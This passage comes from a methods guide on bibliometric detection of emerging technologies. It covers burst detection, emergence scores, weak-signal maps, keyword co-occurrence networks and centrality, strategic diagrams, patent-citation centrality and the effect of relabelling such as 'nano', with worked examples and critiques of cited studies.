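The result depends on the settings, as the same example shows:

| Change to the example | Years in a burst | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 2, γ = 1) | 4 and 5 | 21.2 |
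| s = 1.5 | 4 and 5 | 27.9 |
| s = 3 | None | – |
| s = 3, with ten earlier years of 50 papers each | The same two years | 65.7 |
| One-tenth as many papers throughout, s = 2 | 4 and 5 | 2.1 |
| One-tenth as many papers throughout, s = 2, γ = 2 | None | – |

A higher s restricts the search to steeper rises. With s = 3, the burst state expects 270 papers a year, and the burst disappears because 150 is closer to the ordinary 90. Adding ten quiet years at the start brings it back by lowering the average against which the method compares each year. Two analysts using the same settings can therefore get different results because one downloaded a longer history. The last two rows show that γ matters most when counts are small. In the full-sized example, γ would have to exceed 13 to remove the burst.

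*Detecting Emerging Topics* demonstrates a simpler rule, which flags any year in which a count is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its average. It would miss this burst because the two high years raise both the average and the standard deviation, so year four is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average. With just five years of data, no year can be more than 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so a threshold of 2 would never flag anything.

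Kleinberg tested the method on every word in the titles of papers from two database conferences between 1975 and 2001. The 30 heaviest bursts include "object-oriented" from 1987 to 1994, "mining" from 1995 and "xml" from 1999, the last two of which were still under way when the data end. But the method finds changes in wording, and a person has to work out what caused them. "Data" and "base" also had bursts in the 1970s, largely because many authors then wrote "database" as two words. At two theoretical computer science conferences, "how" had a burst from 1982 to 1988, when titles such as "How to construct random functions" were in fashion.

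A shuffling test can show whether bursts are stronger than chance would produce. Kleinberg shuffled the arrival times of the messages in the e-mail archive 100 times and added up the weights of all bursts each time. The average total was 25,141, compared with 369,980 for the real archive. An analyst could do the same with papers by shuffling their publication years.

Software packages implement different versions of the method, so users should check which one a package contains. According to the documentation for the Python package *BURST DETECTION*, it handles batches such as yearly counts, whereas "pybursts" in Python and "bursts" in R are for continuous streams.

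### Screening thousands of terms: the emergence score

Burst detection can rank every word in a corpus, but it doesn't check whether a term is new or whether more than one group uses it. Alan Porter, Stephen Carley and their colleagues designed the emergence score to include such checks. The score grew out of FUSE, a US intelligence research programme that looked for signs of new technologies in scientific papers and patents. *Technological Emergence Indicators using Emergence Scoring* (Garner, Carley and colleagues, 2017) describes an early algorithm, and *An indicator of technical emergence* (Carley and colleagues, 2018) presents a software script for it. The script runs in VantagePoint, a text-analysis program from Search Technology, where several of the developers work.

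The analyst takes ten years of papers on one field and treats the first three as a base period and the last seven as an active period. In Liu and Porter's revised version, a term must pass five tests before it gets a score.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The term appears in less than 15% of papers from the base period |
| Persistence | It appears in at least three years, and in at least seven papers in the active period |
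| Growth | Its count grows at least 1.5 times as much between the two periods as the number of all papers |
| Community | More than one organisation uses it |
| Scope | It appears in no more than about a tenth of all papers |

The growth test corrects a weakness in the original test, which only required a term to have twice as many papers in the active period as in the base period. The active period has seven years and the base period three, so a term with the same number of papers every year would pass with a ratio of 2.33. The new threshold depends on the field. In nano-enabled drug delivery, the active period has 6.16 times as many papers as the base period, and a term needs a ratio of at least 9.24, which is 1.5 times the field's ratio.

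The community test counts organisations instead of authors, partly because software has trouble telling apart researchers with the same name. Use by several organisations is also better evidence that a term has spread beyond the people who coined it. In the drug-delivery data, each time Liu and Porter raised the required number of organisations by one, about 8% of terms dropped off the list.

Terms that pass all five tests get a score from their recent trend. Let n be the number of papers with the term in a year, N the number of all papers that year, and y = n ÷ √N. With the years numbered from 1 to 10:

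active trend = (y₈ + y₉ + y₁₀) − (y₄ + y₅ + y₆)

recent trend = 10 × [(y₉ + y₁₀) − (y₇ + y₈)]

slope = 10 × (y₁₀ − y₇) ÷ 3

emergence score = 2 × active trend + recent trend + slope

Liu and Porter call a term emerging if it scores at least 1.77.

The formula gives the final year the largest weight, so a special issue in that year can lift a term over the threshold, and slow indexing can keep one below it. The formula also divides by the square root of the number of papers, which only partly corrects for the growth of the field, so a term can get a positive score just by keeping pace with that growth. For example, if a term appears in 80 of 1,600 papers in one year and 125 of 2,500 in a later year, its share is 5% both times, but y rises from 2.0 to 2.5.

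This helps explain why the original method's highest-scoring term in a corpus on dye-sensitised solar cells, which use a dye to capture light, was "dye sensitized solar cell". The scope test removes such terms, and the revised list starts with "photoanode", "counter electrode" and "zinc oxide", which are parts or materials of the cells. Scores are hard to compare across fields. The top term scored 8.3 in a small corpus on non-linear programming, a branch of mathematics, and 39.4 in the much larger drug-delivery corpus.

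Some flagged terms still aren't technologies. The top ten for non-linear programming include "production", "consideration" and "model results". Liu and Porter see "production" as a sign that the field is turning towards applications, which is plausible, but "consideration" probably reflects just a writing habit. They had also tried to remove phrases such as "shed light" by comparing each corpus with a random sample of science papers, but by January 2020 they had dropped that step because a representative sample was hard to obtain.

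Liu and Porter concede that simple growth rates would probably pick out many of the same accelerating topics. The extra tests still help cut a list of many thousands of phrases to a few hundred that someone can read. A later section covers how well flagged terms have predicted subsequent growth.

### Looking for small topics: weak-signal maps

In business strategy, a weak signal is an early and incomplete sign of a change that may become important. Yoon (2012) turned the idea into a word-counting method for web news. Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet, in *System Implementation for the Detection of Weak Signals of the Future*, apply it to scientific papers, newspaper articles and tweets. For each word in each period, the method calculates two numbers:

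visibility = (occurrences of the word ÷ all documents) × [1 − 0.05 × (n − j)]

diffusion = (documents containing the word ÷ all documents) × [1 − 0.05 × (n − j)]

Here j is the number of the period and n is the total number of periods. Visibility counts every occurrence of a word, while diffusion counts each document that contains it once. If a word occurs 300 times in 100 of 2,000 documents in the latest period, its visibility is 0.15 and its diffusion is 0.05. A word with high visibility but low diffusion may come from a few documents that use it many times.

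The part in square brackets gives recent periods more weight. Yoon took the value 0.05 from a group of experts. The weighting raises the growth of every word by the same factor, so it doesn't change which words grow fastest. But over ten periods, it makes a word with a constant share seem to grow by about 6.9% per period, which would matter to an analyst who treated any growth above zero as a signal.

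The analyst then plots each word's average frequency against its average growth, once for visibility and once for diffusion, and divides each plot into four parts:

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Well known but not strong | Strong signal |
| **Rare** | Latent signal | Weak signal |

Whether a topic counts as a strong or weak signal depends on where the dividing lines are set. Hladchenko (2026), in *Emerging and established topics in drone research*, used a language model to sort 65,036 articles from 2020 to 2025 into topics, then divided the topics by whether their share was above or below the mean and whether it was growing. Of 468 topics, 57 were strong signals and 154 were weak ones. Almost half of the articles fell into a residual group instead of a specific topic.

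With these lines, any small topic with a growing share counts as a weak signal, and a third of all topics qualified. Those topics contain 4,815 articles, an average of 31 each over six years, or about five a year. At that size, a few papers can turn growth into decline. If a topic goes from four papers to eight, the interval for its growth ratio runs from 0.6, which is a decline, to 6.6. The map can suggest what to read, but a single topic's place on it is weak evidence that the topic is growing.

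*AutoCluster, AutoTopicModeling, AutoTrendAnalysis* (Abolfadl, Abla and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many papers each topic will have and labels the top half "strong". Half the topics are therefore strong even if all are shrinking. Topics between the 10th and 50th percentiles are "weak" if they are growing, and the rest are "noise". In a set of 50,000 computer science papers, federated learning was strong in the weekly forecast, noise in the monthly one and weak in the yearly one. An analyst who uses such labels should report the time step and the cutoffs, and check whether a topic keeps its label when they change.

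### A comparison on two technologies

Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics*, tried several methods on the same papers. They collected 65,222 records on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and, after cleaning, 10,968 on flash memory, the storage in phones and memory sticks. They also listed in advance the developments a good method should find, such as new types of memory that might replace flash.

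The simplest method subtracted each word's count in one year from its count in the next and listed the largest increases. The second did the same after weighting the words by TF-IDF, which gives a high weight to a word that is frequent in some documents but absent from most others. The third was the original emergence score. The fourth was a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Ranaei and colleagues used a common type, latent Dirichlet allocation, with eight topics for LEDs and fifteen for flash memory.

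| Method | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in raw counts | Mostly general words, such as "memory" and "voltage" | Almost nothing useful |
| Change in TF-IDF weights | Specific materials and components, such as fullerene in memory cells | The list changed greatly from year to year |
| Emergence score | Named technologies, such as phase-change memory, and the organisations working on them | General or well-established terms among the new ones |
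| Topic model | Broad shifts, such as the growth of organic LEDs | Little detail, and small rapid changes were hard to see |

The topic model made some results easier to interpret. "Graphene" appeared on the emergence score's list for LEDs with no indication of why it mattered. The topic model grouped it with zinc oxide and gallium nitride, which shows that researchers were studying it as a material for making LEDs.

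None of the methods corrected for a faulty search. The flash memory search included the phrase "memory cell", which immunologists use for a type of immune cell. Even after cleaning, one of the fifteen topics was mostly medical, and "tcells" had one of the ten largest TF-IDF increases for 2007 to 2008.

Ranaei and colleagues recommend TF-IDF for detailed technical work and topic models for strategy, rather than naming one best method. Their evidence supports this advice better than it would support a ranking. They studied only two technologies, knew how both had developed, and judged for themselves whether a term matched an expected development. They didn't count how many of each method's suggestions were wrong. Two of the four authors, Porter and Carley, also helped create the emergence score.

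The poor result for raw counts has little bearing on someone who already has a technology in mind and wants to follow its share. Ranaei and colleagues used raw counts to discover unknown terms among tens of thousands of single words, and common words always show the largest changes in such a list. They also did not correct for the growing number of papers.

### Choosing a measure

An analyst following a known technology can usually start with its count and share, and add burst detection if the dates matter. The emergence score, weak-signal maps and topic models are mainly for finding terms or themes that nobody chose in advance.

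| Question | Measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How much work is there on this technology? | Count | Whether the database or conference itself grew |
| Is it gaining ground on other subjects? | Share | Whether the denominator is the field or all of science |
| How fast is it growing? | Compound growth of the share, with an interval | Counts in the first and last years |
| When did the rise begin and end? | Burst detection | Other values of s and γ, and a longer history |
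| Which of thousands of terms deserve a closer look? | Emergence score | General words, and the effect of the final year |
| Which small topics may be starting to grow? | Weak-signal map | Number of papers per topic, and where the dividing lines are |
| How are the broad themes of a field shifting? | Topic model | Sample papers from each topic, and other numbers of topics |

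## Using a term's position in a keyword network

Counts, shares and bursts measure how often a term appears. A keyword network also records which other terms appear in the same papers. Each term is a node, and a link joins two terms that co-occur in at least one paper. Of two technologies with 200 papers each, one may belong to a small community that always uses the same few keywords, while the other appears in papers on medicine, farming and transport. Analysts often read the second technology's position as a sign of importance, because it suggests that several fields have a use for the technology.

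### Building the network

The analyst merges the variants of each term, as when counting keywords, and then counts how many papers list each pair of terms together. A paper with the keywords A, B and C adds one to the counts for AB, AC and BC. The number of pairs rises quickly with the length of the list. Five keywords make 10 pairs, but Dotsika and Watkins (2017), in *Identifying potentially disruptive trends by means of keyword network analysis*, mention a paper on social media with 65 keywords, which make 2,080. That one paper, out of 7,844, supplied about 3% of all the links in their social media network. An analyst can limit this effect by leaving out such papers or by giving every paper the same total weight.

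Raw pair counts favour common terms, which meet many other terms simply because they are everywhere. Most co-word studies therefore convert each count into a measure of how strongly two terms belong together. A common choice is the equivalence index:

equivalence = c_ij² ÷ (c_i × c_j)

Here c_i and c_j are the numbers of papers containing each term, and c_ij is the number containing both. If two terms appear in 100 and 50 papers and share 20, their equivalence index is 20² ÷ (100 × 50), or 0.08. The index is the product of two proportions: 20% of the first term's papers contain the second term, and 40% of the second term's papers contain the first. It runs from 0 for terms that never appear together to 1 for terms that always do.

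He describes several alternatives. The table applies them to the same pair of terms in a corpus of 1,000 papers.

| Index | Formula | Value | Pairs that score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | c_ij² ÷ (c_i × c_j) | 0.08 | Terms that seldom appear without each other |
| Inclusion | c_ij ÷ the smaller of c_i and c_j | 0.40 | A narrow term and the broad one it falls under |
| Proximity | c_ij × all papers ÷ (c_i × c_j) | 4 | Terms that meet more often than chance predicts, even if both are rare |
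| Jaccard | c_ij ÷ (c_i + c_j − c_ij) | 0.15 | Terms of similar frequency that overlap |

The equivalence index can overstate the link between rare terms. Two keywords that appear together in one paper and nowhere else get the maximum score of 1. Setting a minimum frequency removes such pairs. One study in He's review kept only topics that occurred at least ten times in five years.

The measure used to link terms can change the whole network. In *Measuring Technological Distance for Patent Mapping*, Yan and Luo (2015) built networks of 121 patent classes from about 3.2 million US patents, using twelve measures of how close two classes are. The two measures they recommend rely on shared references and on inventors who work in both classes. Neither uses the number of patents that carry both class labels, which is the nearest equivalent of keyword co-occurrence.

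Finally, software groups the terms into clusters, which analysts treat as research themes. LEXIMAPPE, the program from the early Paris studies, began with the strongest link in the network and added the next strongest links until the cluster had ten words. Then it started another cluster with the strongest link that remained. Because of this limit, a theme that grows beyond ten words may become two clusters, and an analyst could mistake the growth for a split.

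### Four kinds of centrality

Centrality measures how well connected a node is. An invented network of five terms shows how the main kinds of centrality differ. "Battery" and "electrode" co-occur, "desalination" and "membrane" co-occur, and "graphene" co-occurs with each of the other four. No other pair of terms appears together in a paper.

| Centrality | How to calculate it | Graphene | Each other term |
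|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of terms to which the term has a link | 4 | 2 |
| Betweenness | Proportion of the shortest paths between other terms that pass through it | 0.67 | 0 |
| Closeness | Number of other terms ÷ total number of steps to reach them all | 1 | 0.67 |
| Eigenvector | A score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores, with the highest set to 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

To find graphene's betweenness, the analyst lists the six pairs that the other four terms can form. Battery and electrode are linked directly, as are desalination and membrane. The other four pairs, such as battery and membrane, connect only through graphene, so graphene lies on four of the six shortest paths. To find closeness, the analyst counts the steps from one term to each of the others. Graphene reaches each of the other four terms in one step. Battery reaches electrode and graphene in one step each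 and the other two in two steps each, for a total of six steps and a closeness of 4 ÷ 6.

Eigenvector centrality gives a term more credit for links to well-connected terms. If graphene scores 1 and every other term scores x, the scores of graphene's four neighbours add up to 4x, and those of battery's two neighbours, graphene and one other term, add up to x + 1. Each total has to be the same multiple of the term's own score. For graphene that multiple is 4x, so for battery x + 1 = 4x², which makes x about 0.64.

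A term can be central in a keyword network even if no ideas pass between the fields it links. An analyst might conclude from graphene's position that ideas pass between battery research and water treatment through work on graphene. But if the fifth term were "optimisation" instead, the links and every number in the table would be the same, because some researchers optimise battery electrodes and others optimise desalination membranes. "Optimisation" would then be the most central term by all four measures, although the two groups of researchers may have only the word in common.

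The conclusion about graphene also needs more evidence. No paper in this network mentions both batteries and desalination, so the links alone can't show that either group learned anything from the other. Rotolo and colleagues complain that many methods for detecting emergence are only weakly connected to the concept they are supposed to measure. This criticism applies to betweenness, which was designed to describe positions in a network. Someone still has to show that a position between two groups of words matters for a technology.

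### Separating position from frequency

Much of a term's centrality can come from its frequency. If every paper has five keywords, a term that appears in 10 papers can have at most 40 neighbours, while one that appears in 100 papers can have up to 400. Even if authors combined keywords at random, the common ones would end up in the middle of the network.

The different kinds of centrality also tend to rank the same keywords highest. Dotsika and Watkins list the two highest-scoring keywords on each measure in seven networks, excluding the search term. The top two by degree and by eigenvector centrality are the same in every network. Nine of these 14 keywords are also among the 14 listed for betweenness. Reporting all three measures therefore provides less independent evidence than it may seem to.

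Whether position adds anything to frequency depends on the network. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017) compared citation counts with PageRank for about 6.2 million US patents. PageRank is a relative of eigenvector centrality that Google developed to rank web pages. The two measures give basically the same information in a network where highly cited items have no special tendency to cite one another. Highly cited patents do tend to cite one another, and PageRank was better than citation counts at finding 112 patents that experts had selected as historically significant. When Mariani and colleagues rewired the citations at random while preserving how each patent's count grew over time, PageRank lost its advantage.

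An analyst can test whether a term's position in a keyword network reflects more than its frequency by shuffling the keywords among the papers. Each paper keeps its number of keywords and each keyword keeps its number of papers, but the combinations become random. After a few hundred shuffles, the analyst compares the term's real centrality with its average in the shuffled networks. If "optimisation" has a betweenness of 0.20 in the real network and averages 0.19 in the shuffled ones, its position follows almost entirely from its frequency. A term with 0.05 in the real network and an average of 0.01 in the shuffled ones may be more interesting, despite its lower score.

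Individual links between terms need the same correction. Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000 papers, 50 are about batteries, 100 mention graphene and 400 mention optimisation. Of the 50 battery papers, 20 mention graphene and 20 mention optimisation.

expected co-occurrence = c_i × c_j ÷ all papers

Battery and graphene appear together in 20 papers, as do battery and optimisation. Chance alone would give the first pair 5 shared papers, so they appear together four times as often as expected. It would give the second pair 20, so that link isn't evidence of a specific connection between batteries and optimisation. Yan and Luo describe a version of this correction that subtracts the expected number from the observed number and divides the result by the size of a typical chance fluctuation. This gives about 7 for battery and graphene, and 0 for battery and optimisation.

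For the remaining cases, it can help to chart each topic's prevalence against its degree, as *Evaluating latent content within unstructured text* does. This separates topics that are merely popular from those with unusually many connections. The analyst can also delete generic words before building the network. According to He, when Callon deleted words that unified a whole field without adding information, the maps became simpler but kept their structure. As with a term family, the analyst should choose which words to delete before seeing the results.

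### The University of Westminster study

Dotsika and Watkins wanted to identify disruptive technologies before they opened up a market to many new customers and displaced established products. They chose seven subjects that business and government reports already described as disruptive: 3D printing, big data, Bitcoin, cloud technologies, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), massive open online courses (MOOCs) and social media. They collected 31,386 papers from the Web of Science, published up to June 2015, and built a separate network of author keywords for each subject. The networks ranged from 116 keywords for Bitcoin to 20,342 for cloud technologies.

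Generic words ranked near the top, as they did in the five-term example. "Security" had the highest centrality across most of the subjects, and the other influential shared keywords were "education" or "learning", "internet", "performance", "privacy" and "quality". A second study by Dotsika and Watkins, on communications and information processing, also singled out "security". Security is a concern in cloud computing, so its high ranking makes sense, but it isn't a technology a company could invest in. Dotsika and Watkins interpret the shared keywords as a sign that a subject has matured, and say that other evidence, such as sales, would have to confirm this.

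Part of each network's shape comes from the search. Because every paper in a network matches the same search term, most keywords link to that term directly or through one other keyword. "Big data" has a betweenness of 0.67 in its own network, and "cloud" has 0.61 in its own. Removing the search term before calculating centrality would show how the other keywords connect without it. The strong clustering in all seven networks is also less informative than it looks, because every paper links all its keywords to one another.

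Dotsika and Watkins also looked for trends at the edge of the network, among keywords far from all the others, but they couldn't tell emerging topics from narrow specialisms. In the cloud network, the most remote keywords included "kishino knot" and "bracket polynomial", which belong to the mathematics of knots. The search had included "virtualization", which has a different meaning in knot theory, and this is probably why those keywords appeared.

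The study's main forecasting rule selects keywords with high closeness but low degree, meaning they lie a short distance from all the other keywords but have few direct links. Dotsika and Watkins applied it to earlier snapshots of the networks, such as the social media papers from before 2010. It selected Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, as well as programmable networks and fuzzy clustering, a method of sorting data into overlapping groups. They conclude that most of the selected keywords later became disruptive trends.

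The study looked back at known cases and did not test forecasts. Facebook and YouTube were already household names by the end of 2009. For Bitcoin, the "earlier" snapshot was the complete set of papers, yet Dotsika and Watkins count a Bitcoin keyword, distributed denial of service (an attack that floods a website with traffic), among the trends that later proved disruptive. They left out generic keywords by hand and judged for themselves which of the rest had succeeded. They acknowledge that some selected keywords did not become disruptive but don't say how many, so nobody can calculate the rule's precision. Calculating recall would require a list of the disruptive trends the rule should have found, which they don't provide.

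Some of the closeness scores also conflict with the study's definition. In the cloud network, "security" is linked to 5% of the other keywords. The remaining 95% must be at least two steps away, so the closeness of "security" can't exceed 0.51, but the study reports 0.71. For the Internet of Things, the limit for "security" is 0.54, and the study again reports 0.71. Since the forecasting rule depends on closeness, anyone relying on it would first need to recalculate the scores.

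Dotsika and Watkins left validation to future work and named candidates for it, including blockchain, organic computing and stacked autoencoders, a type of neural network. Blockchain has since become famous, but one success doesn't establish the rule's precision.

### Strategic diagrams

Many co-word studies describe the position of a whole theme instead of a single term. This practice began after a 1980s evaluation compared co-word maps with citation maps of five disciplines. According to He, the co-word results were hard to interpret and some experts doubted their reliability. The method's developers responded with the strategic diagram, which plots each cluster of terms by its centrality and density.

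Callon's centrality measures how strongly a cluster connects to the rest of the network. It is usually the sum of the strengths of all links between terms in the cluster and terms outside it. Density measures how strongly the terms in the cluster connect to one another, and is usually the average strength of the links between them. Suppose a cluster contains "battery", "electrode" and "electrolyte", and link strength is measured by equivalence values. If the links between these terms have values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the cluster's density is 0.20. If it has three outside links, with values of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, its centrality is 0.15.

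The diagram puts centrality on the horizontal axis and density on the vertical one, with the dividing lines at the medians.

| | Low centrality | High centrality |
|---|---|---|
| **High density** | A well-organised speciality with few connections to the rest of the field | A developed theme at the heart of the field |
| **Low density** | A marginal theme | A loosely organised theme with many connections, which may become important |

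Funders may be most interested in the lower right, since a theme there matters to many others but still lacks a structure of its own. A cluster can also appear there because it contains a general word like "optimisation". When centrality is the sum of a cluster's outside links, a cluster with fifteen links of only 0.01 each scores 0.15, the same as the battery cluster. Some studies instead use the square root of the sum of the squared link values, which gives more weight to strong links. The battery cluster then scores 0.096 and the cluster with fifteen weak links 0.039.

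Using medians makes every position relative. Half the themes are always "central", even in a fragmenting field, and a theme can become peripheral because others gained connections while its own stayed the same. Leaving aside ties, the number of leading themes in the upper right always equals the number of marginal themes in the lower left, so this equality is a result of using medians and not a finding about the field.

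The review by He describes several studies which found that themes with high centrality or high density, but not both, were more likely to change their content than themes with both. Other researchers used the ratio of centrality to density to predict a theme's future. They took a ratio near 1 to mean that a theme was in the mainstream and a ratio far from 1 to mean that it was losing favour. But the ratio depends on the formulas used. For the battery cluster, it is 0.75 with the simple sum and 0.48 with the square root, so a value of 1 has no special meaning unless the analyst can justify the scales.

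To follow a theme through time, the analyst has to decide which cluster in one period corresponds to which in the next. A common method compares their words:

similarity = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the first cluster + words in the second)

If a cluster of seven words and a later cluster of four share four words, their similarity is (2 × 4) ÷ (7 + 4), or 0.73. When researchers rename their subject, a theme can seem to disappear and a new one to emerge, which the next section covers.

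A few documents can also suddenly change a term's position. In an early study of patents, "enzyme" was one of the central terms in 1980 but had disappeared from the map by 1981. The change came from a small number of patents that introduced new subjects and rearranged the links. The shift was real, but it did not mean that interest in enzymes had collapsed.

### Leydesdorff's objection

Analysts who use keyword networks assume that a word plays much the same part in every paper that contains it. Leydesdorff (1997), in *Why Words and Co-words Cannot Map the Development of the Sciences*, tested this on the full texts of 18 biochemistry articles about the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. He chose a narrow speciality because word use should be most consistent there. He removed common function words and kept only words that occurred at least three times in at least one article, which left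 1,287 words with 28,422 occurrences.

For each article, Leydesdorff counted how often each word appeared in the introduction, methods, results and conclusion. He then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of items with similar patterns, to sort the words into three roles. Theoretical words were typical of the conclusion, observational words of the results and methodological words of the methods section. This worked in 17 of the 18 articles. The exception had a long introduction and read more like a review. In one article, the words alone were enough to assign 163 of 165 sentences to the correct section.

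Many words changed roles from one article to another. Of the 95 words beginning with A, 39 (41%) had a different role in at least one article, including central terms of the speciality such as "aggregation", "AMP" and "ATP". Leydesdorff also checked, for each role, whether words had similar weights in pairs of articles. The correlation was statistically significant in 75.6% of pairs for methodological words, 28.7% for observational words and 17.6% for theoretical words. He concluded that an analyst who sees a change in a word network can't tell whether researchers have connected their concepts differently or have begun to use the words for something else.

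Jean-Pierre Courtial, one of the founders of co-word analysis, defended it in *Comments on Leydesdorff's article* (Courtial, 1998). According to He's summary, Courtial replied that co-word analysis uses words as indicators of links between texts, not for their meaning, so what matters is that a word connects to X in one case and to Y in another. In *Reply about using co-words*, Leydesdorff (1998) answered that such links can't support conclusions about strategic positions.

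Courtial's reply is a reasonable defence of the original project, which studied how scientists connect their problems to other people's interests. If two groups both write "ATP", the shared word may help them find each other's work, even if one group studies it and the other uses it as a reagent. But if a word marks a link "whatever it means", its growing centrality can't show that a particular technology is becoming more important, which is what a technology analyst needs to know.

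Leydesdorff's evidence is weaker than his title suggests. The 41% includes any word that changed role at least once across as many as 17 articles, and he doesn't report how often a typical word changes. A word can also change role without changing meaning. ATP, for example, is the same molecule in a methods section as in a conclusion. A homonym such as "SOF" is a more serious problem for someone tracking a technology.

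A term's role still matters, because many successful techniques start as objects of research and end as routine tools. A keyword network does not distinguish these roles, and a technique may even gain links as it becomes routine. Leydesdorff found that methodological words were by far the most consistent, and he suggests that methods sections may be suitable for following the development of instruments. An analyst with access to full texts could count mentions of a technique separately in methods sections and in conclusions. A growing number of mentions in methods sections would suggest that researchers are using the technique, but evidence of use by firms would have to come from other sources, such as job and survey data.

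Leydesdorff later drew word maps himself. In *Measuring the Meaning of Words in Contexts*, Leydesdorff and Hellsten (2006) compared maps from different settings to see how a word's surroundings changed. For the dispute over whether pollen from genetically modified maize harms monarch butterflies, they mapped the original scientific letter and four press releases separately. In the letter, "pollen" and "monarch" belonged to different groups of words. They measured similarity with the cosine. When the data record only whether a text contains a word, the cosine is the square root of the equivalence index (0.28 for the pair of terms that scores 0.08), so both measures put pairs in the same order. The new step was to use the maps to look for signs that a word's meaning had changed, instead of assuming that it stayed the same. A technology analyst can do this by listing a term's strongest links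 in each period and reading some of the papers when the list changes.

### Patent citations and rates of improvement

Network position has a better record with patents. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee studied 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured over many years, and looked for features of their patents that correlated with rapid improvement. The strongest correlation was with centrality in the network of citations between US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.8 between this centrality and the logarithm of the yearly improvement rate.

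The measure resembles betweenness. It counts how often a patent lies on a chain of citations, of any length, that connects other patents. Older patents and those in busy fields would have an advantage, so Triulzi and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomised networks. In these, each patent kept the number of citations it made and received, the proportion of its citations that stayed within its own field, and the age differences between citing and cited patents. The resulting scores run from 0 to 1, and a technology's score is the average over a set of patents. The original study used the patents that a technology's own patents cite. Singh and colleagues used the technology's own patents, three years after the patent office granted them, and fitted this equation:

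yearly improvement rate = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974)

They also multiply the result by a correction for converting logarithms back into rates. Without this correction, an average centrality of 0.5 corresponds to an improvement of 15.5% a year, and 0.6 to 28.8%.

A correlation of 0.8 means that centrality accounts for about 64% of the variation in the logarithm of the rates. With only 30 technologies, treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. The true correlation may be somewhat lower than 0.8, because the researchers tried several measures on the same technologies and chose the best. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes an earlier patent model by Benson and Magee, based on citations and publication dates, that explained 76% of the variation in improvement rates across 28 technologies.

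Singh and colleagues used their equation to estimate annual rates of technical progress for 1,757 groups of patents. The estimates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing networks of client and server computers. Most are unchecked predictions, because measured rates exist for only a few dozen technologies. A group's estimated rate had little relation to its number of patents, so the volume of documents may be a poor guide to technical progress.

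The result does not carry over to keyword networks, first because their links differ from patent citations. A citation runs from a later patent to an earlier one and usually means that the new invention builds on the old one or serves a similar purpose, so a chain of citations can trace a line of development. Links between keywords have no direction, and two keywords may share a paper because one technology improves the other, because the paper compares them, or because one is a general term such as "optimisation". A path from "battery" through "optimisation" to "membrane" therefore doesn't trace a line of development.

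The nodes also differ, because a patent describes one dated invention and the references it makes are fixed, while a keyword can keep gaining links for decades as its meaning shifts. Singh and colleagues averaged the centrality of at least 100 patents per group and did not measure the position of a technology's name. They chose the patents by official class, so a fashionable word could not raise the score by itself.

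Triulzi and colleagues compared their measure with records of actual performance, whereas Dotsika and Watkins compared theirs with their own judgement of which trends had become disruptive. A fair test would be to calculate keyword centrality for the same 30 technologies, correct it for frequency, and check whether it predicts the measured improvement rates better than the number of papers does.

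## Telling a change of vocabulary from a change in the technology

Relabelling, which means describing existing work by a newer or more popular name, can change both keyword counts and keyword networks even when the technology has not changed. The new name appears more often and the old one less often.

### New labels for old work

Nanotechnology was originally supposed to produce machines built atom by atom. Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the subject, complained in *"Nano" a gigantic label* (2003) that scientists were instead doing chemistry, biology and materials science at small scales and calling it "nano" to make it sound more impressive.

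When researchers give existing work a new name, the usual explanation is money. Advanced Science News' *What's in a Name?* mentions the cynics' view that much nanoscience is older work under a new brand that attracts funding. When a government calls for nanotechnology proposals, a chemist who has made fine powders for twenty years can apply by calling them nanoparticles, and the resulting papers will use the word too. This need not be dishonest, since the particles may well be small enough to qualify.

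Authors may also change labels because a reviewer may think a paper that uses last decade's term is dated, and readers who search for the new term will miss it. Pollack and Adler (2015), in *Emergent trends and passing fads in project management research*, point out that authors often write titles to attract readers, and that some publishers make them choose from a list of keywords that may not fit the paper well.

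Complaints about relabelling are easier to find than measurements of it. A 2004 study by Joachim Schummer came close to measuring it, using more than 600 papers from eight nanotechnology journals. Of these, 63.5% had authors from a single discipline, and mixed teams were only slightly more common than in a leading chemistry journal. A new field that drew several disciplines together should have produced many mixed teams, so the result fits relabelling. It also fits chemists and physicists each doing new work at small scales without needing one another. Schummer also noted that a search for "nano" in titles misses papers on fullerenes and quantum dots, which are undisputedly nanotechnology. The count will therefore rise whenever researchers on these topics add the prefix to their titles.

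The Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* asks whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists or relabel their work yet again if nano funding dried up and the word "nano" doomed a grant application. An analyst can check for relabelling by comparing keyword frequencies with the dates when funding programmes began and ended. If "nano" rises and falls with the funding while "quantum dot" and "thin film" keep to their earlier trends, the funding probably changed the label more than the research.

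Researchers in artificial intelligence have even more labels to choose from. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) lists the terms it uses to flag AI papers in OpenAlex, with a count for each. "Machine learning" has 345,707, "deep learning" 180,207, "artificial intelligence" 156,690 and "artificial neural network" 147,165. If none of the papers on artificial neural networks now use the term "artificial intelligence", and a fifth of them had used it as well, its count would be 19% higher with no extra research. The counts don't measure how much relabelling of this kind has happened.

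*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for 255 machine learning terms and collected 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. After 2015, "data mining" and "image processing" became less prominent across fields, while "machine learning" and "deep learning" became more prominent. Part of this is a real change of method, because deep networks learn image features that programmers used to design by hand. But data mining and machine learning share many algorithms, so some researchers could have changed the name they used and kept the same software.

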